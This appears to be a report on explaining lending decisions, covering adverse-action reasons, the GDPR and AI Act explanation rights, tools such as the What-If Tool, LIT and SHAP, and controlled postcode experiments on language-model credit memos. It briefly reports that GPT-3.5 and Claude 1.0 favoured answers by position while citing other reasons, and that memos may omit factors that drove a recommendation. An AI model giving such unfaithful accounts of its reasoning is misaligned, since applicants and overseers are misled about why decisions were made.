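| Debt-to-income | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Missed payments | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Years employed | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The missed payment comes first in one column and debt comes first in the other. With only three factors, her letter could list both either way. In a model with 20 features, the choice of baseline could determine which four appear in the letter. The law therefore accepts that more than one list of reasons can be right. SHAP values for the boosted trees can also use either group as the baseline.

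The memo has no points to compare. If a loan officer makes the decision, the commentary requires reasons based on the factors the officer actually reviewed. An officer who studied the file and used the memo only as a summary can give those reasons. An officer who simply adopted the memo's recommendation would probably repeat its stated reasons, and the hint experiments showed that these may leave out something that changed the recommendation.

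In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, took the position in a circular that lenders cannot excuse vague reasons by saying that their algorithm is too complex to understand. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

### Two rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

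The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, so a printout of all the boosted trees would fail this test. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, could be sufficient.

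If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A bank that rents a language model may not have the information.

Counterfactuals are also harder to state for a model that gives different answers to the same file. With the regression, the bank can tell the applicant the debt ratio at which it would have approved her. With the memo, the bank might generate 100 versions at her actual ratio and 100 at a lower one, and find that 80 of the first set and 30 of the second recommend refusal. The lower ratio makes refusal much less likely, but the bank can't tell her that it would have changed her result.

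This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. A lender can't always avoid it by having an employee sign the letter. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must also significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide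 such a right.

In the credit memo example, the bank could fairly easily describe the model's role, which was to read the file and draft a recommendation for an officer, who then decided. If the officer had relied on the memo, the bank would find it harder to give the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's 2024 text, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which may in practice delay Article 86 too, because it depends on the same category.

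### Should a model have to explain more than a loan officer does?

Loan officers can't describe what happens in their brains when they refuse an application, but the law accepts their reasons. Some philosophers conclude that AI should not have to meet a higher standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and therefore ask too much of algorithms. They would accept the kind of reasons people give each other, without an account of the algorithm's inner workings. If a model made better decisions than loan officers, requiring a fuller explanation could leave applicants worse off.

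There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 did much the same when they favoured an answer because of its position and then gave other reasons for it.

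One objection is that an applicant, a manager or a court can question an officer. Questioning works partly because the officer remembers the case and risks being caught in a contradiction. A language model can also answer questions, but its answers may not describe how it produced the memo. This is a difference of degree, because the officer may also misremember.

Human officers and models differ more clearly in responsibility. A bank can retrain or dismiss an officer who refuses people for bad reasons, and the officer knows this in advance. A model cannot be held responsible in this way, so the bank must take responsibility, as MAS's guidelines make explicit. But a bank that doesn't know why its model refuses people may not know what to correct.

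A model's mistakes can also spread further than one person's. An applicant who meets a prejudiced officer can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same model, she may get the same recommendation everywhere.

The comparison with people supports asking a model for the same kind of reasons a bank officer would give, in terms the applicant can understand, but not trusting those reasons as much as the officer's, especially since a model is easier to test. In an afternoon, a bank can give a language model the same file 100 times with a different postcode each time, then check whether the recommendations change and, if they do, whether the memos mention the postcode. The bank couldn't run this test on an officer, who would notice the repeated file.

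## Which explanation tools cover which cases?

A bank can change an applicant's postcode and run the model again without an attribution method, as long as it can run the model as often as it likes. Google researchers built the What-If Tool, a free program with a visual interface, for this kind of experiment. The tool works only with models that return a number or a class, but the experiment also works on models that write text.

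### What the What-If Tool does

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for examining a trained model without writing much code. The user loads a model and a sample of data, such as the bank's boosted trees and 2,000 past applications. The tool sends records to the model and displays the outputs, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The simplest approach is to edit a record and rerun the model. In the paper's main example, a neural network predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the score from 0.336 to 0.991. An attribution for the original record would have divided the difference between 0.336 and a baseline among the inputs, but it would not have shown the score at $20,000.

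The tool can also find the most similar record that the model put in a different class. For numeric features, it measures similarity with

distance = Σ |difference between the two records| / standard deviation of the feature

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for the debt-to-income ratio, 0.5 for missed payments and six years for time in the job. The refused applicant has a ratio of 40%, one missed payment and five years in her job. An approved applicant with a ratio of 34%, one missed payment and eight years in the job is at a distance of 0.6 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.1. Another approved applicant differs from her only in having no missed payments but is at a distance of 2, so the tool would show the first approved applicant.

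If two records differ in a categorical feature, such as the type of employment contract, the tool adds the probability that two random records have the same value. When 90% of applicants have permanent contracts and 10% have temporary ones, a mismatch adds 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Wexler and colleagues call the nearest such record a counterfactual. It describes a real person, so its combination of values is possible, but matching it is rarely the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. In the census example, the nearest person with a positive prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This seems to contradict the edit, in which a larger gain raised the score.

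A plot of the score against capital gains resolved the puzzle by showing that the network gave low scores for small gains and higher scores for both zero and large gains. The tool can draw this curve for one person or average the curves over the whole dataset, which gives a partial dependence plot. By default, it calculates the score at ten evenly spaced values. Capital gains in the data run up to about $100,000, so these values would be about $11,000 apart and could miss a dip at $3,000. The user can set a narrower range, but would first have to suspect something unusual there.

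Users can also compare groups, such as men and women. The tool shows accuracy and error rates for each group and how they change when the user moves either group's cut-off. It can also search for separate cut-offs that give both groups the same share of positive predictions, or the same accuracy. In the census example, equal shares required a higher cut-off for men and a lower one for women. A lender that used separate cut-offs for men and women could be breaking the law, so a bank would mainly use this feature to measure the gap between the groups.

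The user can say how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the tool finds the best cut-off for the loaded data. If the bank considers a default four times as costly as turning away a good borrower, and the predicted probabilities are accurate, it should lend when the probability of repayment is above 80%. At 80%, the expected costs of lending and refusing are equal (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8).

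In two of the paper's case studies, users found faults with these simple operations. A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records into the tool and noticed that the curve for one supposedly important feature was flat for every record. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production. A software engineer comparing two versions of a medical model saw that one almost always predicted higher values, and traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. The tool's developers chose these success stories, but both faults were real, and finding them didn't require an attribution.

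### What it accepts, and whether anyone maintains it

The What-If Tool supports regression models and classifiers with two or more classes, and it works with tables, images or text. One demonstration on the *What-If Tool* page by PAIR, the Google research group behind the tool, compares two models that rate how toxic online comments are. Wexler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data or 2,000 small images.

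A programmer can connect other models by writing a short function. PAIR's *Using Custom Prediction Functions* requires the function to return one number per record for a regression, or a list of class scores for a classifier. A credit memo is text, so the bank would first have to reduce it to a score.

The What-If Tool displays attributions that the user's own function or Google's cloud service supplies, according to PAIR's *Exploring Attributions in the What-If Tool*. It does not calculate SHAP values or any other attributions itself. It can sort features by attribution, average the attributions for each group, and find the nearest record by attribution instead of by feature values. Any weakness in the attributions carries over to these displays.

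Development of the What-If Tool has largely stopped. PyPI's *witwidget* page, where users get the tool, still offers version 1.8.1, and RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates that release to 12 October 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last code change in September 2024. Nobody has formally retired the project, but a bank should check that the tool runs with current versions of the bank's other software before using it. The bank could also reproduce the edits and curves with a few lines of its own code.

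### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, a second Google tool, for models that process language. LIT also lets users edit an input and compare the results, but unlike the What-If Tool, it can calculate attributions itself. It can also generate edits automatically, for example by searching for a small set of words whose removal flips a classifier's prediction.

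PAIR's *Releases* page shows how LIT has expanded. Version 0.4 added basic support for tables and images, partial dependence plots, and separate cut-offs for different groups, so LIT now does much of what the What-If Tool does. The "L" has stood for "Learning" since version 0.5. Version 1.1 added sequence salience, a feature for generative models.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) explains how sequence salience works in the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). The user enters a prompt and selects part of the model's answer. LIT then uses gradients to score every earlier token, including those the model wrote, and displays the scores as a heat map over the text. Users can also supply an answer the model did not give, to see which parts of the prompt would make it more likely.

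Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a long prompt, so LIT can add them up by word, sentence or paragraph. Adding them up can make long passages look too important. A 50-token paragraph with a score of 0.02 per token gets a total of 1.0, twice the total of a five-token sentence with 0.1 per token. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this bias but say that it has not been a major problem in informal use.

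In one example, a model prompted to recommend dishes described a quiche as "worth trying" for a customer who couldn't eat eggs. The heat map highlighted a line in one of the prompt's sample answers about onion soup containing onions, which the sample customer disliked. The next line recommended the soup anyway, but the map did not mark this faulty recommendation as the cause. It drew attention to the right part of the prompt, and the developer then had to read it, correct the sample and run the model again.

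In another example, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong, and its heat map was spread evenly over the earlier numbers. After the developer simplified the notation in the prompt, the map concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. A sensible-looking heat map therefore does not guarantee a sensible calculation. Tenney and colleagues write that most methods of this kind "do not causally predict model behavior" and recommend them as a guide to what to try next.

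Gradient-based heat maps require access to the model's weights. The paper provides working code for four families of open models (Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2). A bank that rents a model through an interface that returns only text could not use these heat maps, but it could still use the edit-and-rerun approach.

LIT is newer than the What-If Tool but also has few recent releases. PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page still lists Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), released on 20 December 2024, as the current version. The page describes the project as under active development by a small team.

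### What the software libraries support

Programmers who don't need a visual interface can use the SHAP library instead. It is the best maintained of the tools here, with releases in March and May 2026 according to SHAP's *Release notes*. It includes the tree and kernel algorithms, several methods for neural networks, and a wrapper for using LIME on tables.

The release notes also show that the software can get attributions wrong even when the theory is sound. Version 0.52.0 corrected the library's graphics-card code so that missing values in boosted trees follow the same branch as in the original model. An earlier release fixed incorrect SHAP values for missing data in some other tree models. A bank that keeps SHAP values as a record of its refusals should therefore also record which version of the library produced them.

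For text, SHAP tests only some combinations of words, which greatly reduces the number of model runs. In its examples for generative models, the model scores possible outputs instead of generating text. In *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, GPT-2 predicts the next word, and SHAP treats each of the most likely words as a separate class. *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* keeps a whole output fixed. The input is "I know many people who are [target]", the output is "They love their vodka!", and the user inserts different nationalities to see which make "vodka" more likely. This combines attribution with a controlled edit of the input.

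Captum is a library of explanation methods for models built with PyTorch, a programming framework. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) added functions for analysing what generative language models have learned to associate. Inseq, also based on PyTorch, specialises in models that generate sequences. Inseq's version 0.7.0 is dated 2 February 2026, according to Gitpedia, which copies project descriptions from GitHub. Tenney and colleagues say both libraries could supply the gradients for LIT's heat maps.

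### Tools and cases

In this table, "works" means that the tool can produce a result for this kind of model, whether or not the result is faithful.

| Case | Does a picture suffice? | SHAP | LIME | What-If Tool | A better choice | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression or small tree | Yes | Works, but adds little | Works, but adds little | Works, useful for comparing groups | Show the formula or the tree | Whether the learned pattern holds in the world |
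| Boosted trees | Only as a summary | Exact for the score | Works, depends on kernel width | Works | SHAP plus edits, or a readable model if equally accurate | How hundreds of trees combine the features |
| Image or text classifier | No | Works on a class score | Works on words or image patches | Works, but draws no curves for images | Edit words or regions and rerun, with LIT for text | Which concepts the network uses inside |
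| Language model used as a classifier | No | Works with fixed labels | Works with fixed labels | Works through a custom function | Change one fact at a time and rerun | Where the model learned its criteria |
| Language model writing free text | No | Only for a chosen score | Only for a chosen score | No | Repeated controlled edits | Why it chose this wording |
| Answers from supplied documents | No | Only for a chosen statement, many runs | Only for a chosen statement | No | ContextCite, then delete the passage and rerun | Whether the statement is true |
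| Image generator | No | Rarely practical | Rarely practical | No | Change one word and compare many pairs of images, each pair with the same starting noise | Which training images mattered |
| Agent | No | Only for patterns across many runs | Only for single steps | No | Keep a full log and rerun from a changed step in a copy of the system | What would have happened in systems the bank can't copy |

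Entries in the "better choice" column increasingly involve changing something and running the model again, because an edit relies on fewer assumptions than an attribution. The output doesn't have to start as a number, as long as someone can tell whether two sets of outputs differ in the respect that matters. The input can be a page of prose whose parts interact, because the rest of the page stays the same when one part is edited. If the outputs vary randomly, the comparison needs more runs but is still valid.

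The disadvantage of edits is that each one answers only one question. An attribution ranks all the features at once, which is useful when nobody knows which features to check.

### A refusal by boosted trees

Suppose the boosted trees give the applicant a 24% risk of default, and the bank lends at 20% or below. The bank first calculates SHAP values against a group of approved applicants. The largest contribution comes from her missed payment, followed by her debt. The bank could do this with the SHAP library and display the results in the What-If Tool. Google's tutorial *Analyzing a financial ML model deployed on Cloud AI Platform* uses the tool to examine boosted trees trained to predict mortgage approvals.

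Next, the bank looks at the most similar approved applicant, who has a debt-to-income ratio of 34% and eight years in the job. Staff can't show her another customer's file, but they can test each difference on her own:

- With a ratio of 34% and nothing else changed, her risk is 21%.
- With eight years in the job and nothing else changed, it is 22%.
- With both changes, it is 19%.

Neither difference alone would have changed the decision. The bank then tries lower debt ratios and finds that a ratio of 31% would have been enough on its own. Removing the missed payment would have reduced her risk to 15%. In the refusal letter, the bank can now give the missed payment and the debt as the main reasons and add that this model would have approved her at a debt ratio of 31%.

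Staff have to edit related features together, such as the number of missed payments and the months since the last one, to avoid testing an applicant who could not exist.

This procedure is close to what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends. The ICO's *Task 3* guidance tells organisations with black-box models to combine a visualisation, a measure of each variable's importance and interactions, and a tool for exploring alternatives. It classes random forests and neural networks as black boxes, and regressions and decision trees as broadly interpretable if they don't have too many inputs. It also warns that these tools won't give a full picture of an opaque model. The bank can say what would have changed the decision, but it still can't explain how the 500 trees produced the 24% figure.

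### A language model that sorts applications

Suppose the bank has a language model mark each application "approve", "refuse" or "refer to an officer". If the software always inserts the same fields into the same template, and the model returns only a label, most of the older tools work again. A programmer can write a function that fills in the template, runs the model and returns a score for each label. The What-If Tool, SHAP and LIME can then treat that function as an ordinary classifier.

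Some vendors withhold the probabilities that would serve as class scores. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* says GPT-5 and Claude don't provide them, while GPT-4 and Gemini provide only the highest ones. It points out that Shapley values can use a fixed class instead. For the bank, the score would be 1 if the model answers "refuse" and 0 otherwise.

This works, but it misses changes in probability that don't change the answer. Suppose removing the employment history lowers the probability of "refuse" from 95% to 55%. If the model always returns its most probable label, the answer is still "refuse", so the score stays at 1 and the employment history appears to have no effect. If the vendor allows random draws, the bank can run each version 20 times and would expect about 19 refusals with the employment history and 11 without it. Testing all 32 combinations of a five-part file this way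 takes 640 runs for one applicant.

Testing a specific question takes fewer runs. To see how the label depends on debt, the bank could insert ten different debt ratios into the applicant's file and run each version 20 times, or 200 runs in total. Every version of the file is complete, so the results don't depend on how the model handles missing fields. The resulting curve might show that refusals rise steadily with debt, or that they jump at a debt ratio of 40%. A single attribution for debt could not show either pattern.

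The bank may not need a language model here. If every field is already a number in a table, a regression could probably sort the applications. The ICO advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It reports that some banks and insurers use opaque models as "challengers", for comparison or to find useful variables, but keep interpretable models for decisions about customers.

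A language model is more useful when applications include letters or other free text, but it doesn't have to sort the applications itself. It could extract facts from a letter, such as "changed jobs in March", into fields that an officer can check and a regression can use. The bank would then need to verify the extracted facts, which is easier than explaining a judgement because they can be compared with the letter.

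If the bank lets the language model sort applications, it should keep a fixed set of test applications and rerun them whenever the vendor updates the model, because an explanation of the earlier version's labels may not apply to the new one.

### A language model that writes the credit memo

The third model reads the applicant's whole file and writes a memo recommending refusal. An officer wants to know whether the applicant's postcode influenced the recommendation.

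If the bank computes an attribution by deleting the postcode and measuring how much less likely the recommendation becomes, it can miss the difference between two postcodes, which is what the officer asked about. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 30% of memos with the applicant's real postcode, 30% with no postcode, and 44% with a postcode from a poorer district. Her postcode gets a score of zero because deleting it changes nothing, yet the model would recommend refusal more often for an otherwise identical applicant from the poorer district.

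The bank can answer the question with a controlled edit:

1. Choose two postcodes and decide in advance what to measure, such as whether the memo's last line recommends refusal.
2. Make two copies of the file that differ only in the postcode, and check that the rest of the address and the credit report don't contradict it.
3. Use the same model version, instructions and temperature for both copies.
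4. Generate many memos from each copy, alternating between them so that any change in the vendor's service affects both.
5. Compare the shares of memos that recommend refusal.

Comparing just one memo from each copy would prove nothing, because two memos from the same copy can also disagree. Suppose the bank generates 200 memos per postcode, and 60 recommend refusal for her own postcode and 88 for the other. The shares are 30% and 44%, a difference of 14 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

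√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.048

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 23 points. Random draws are therefore an unlikely explanation. These figures are invented, but they show the scale of the experiment. Smaller effects take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, the bank would need roughly 1,400 memos per postcode.

A language model may also react to almost any edit, so the bank should test one that ought not to matter, such as changing the application's reference number. If that also moves the share of refusals by 14 points, the problem is general instability rather than the postcode.

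So far, the result applies to one applicant and two postcodes. To learn whether the model treats districts differently in general, the bank needs many files and several postcodes from each kind of district. With 100 files, it could generate ten memos for each of the two versions of each file, or 2,000 memos, and calculate the difference in refusal rate for each file. If the differences average 6 percentage points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25 / √100 = 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 11 points. Generating more memos per file would not make up for having too few files, because applicants differ.

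A bank with access to the model's probabilities could use a quicker version, similar to SHAP's vodka example. It would calculate the probability of the sentence "I recommend refusing this application" with each postcode. This needs no random draws, but it measures only one wording. If the bank also keeps the rest of the memo the same, it measures only the postcode's direct effect on that sentence, as with ContextCite.

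The experiment shows that the postcode affects the recommendation, but not why. The model may associate the district with low incomes, with an ethnic group or with something in its training data that nobody at the bank has thought of. More edits can help narrow down the reason. For example, the bank could state the district's average income in both copies and see whether the difference between the recommendations shrinks.

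If changing the postcode made no difference, that would reassure the bank only about the postcodes it tested. The applicant's name, school or employer could carry similar information, and the bank would need to change each one separately to test it.

The memos from the experiment also show whether the model's stated reasons include the district. If the recommendations depend on the district, the bank could remove the postcode from the prompt, since an officer can assess a borrower without it. The bank could then repeat the test with the rest of the address.
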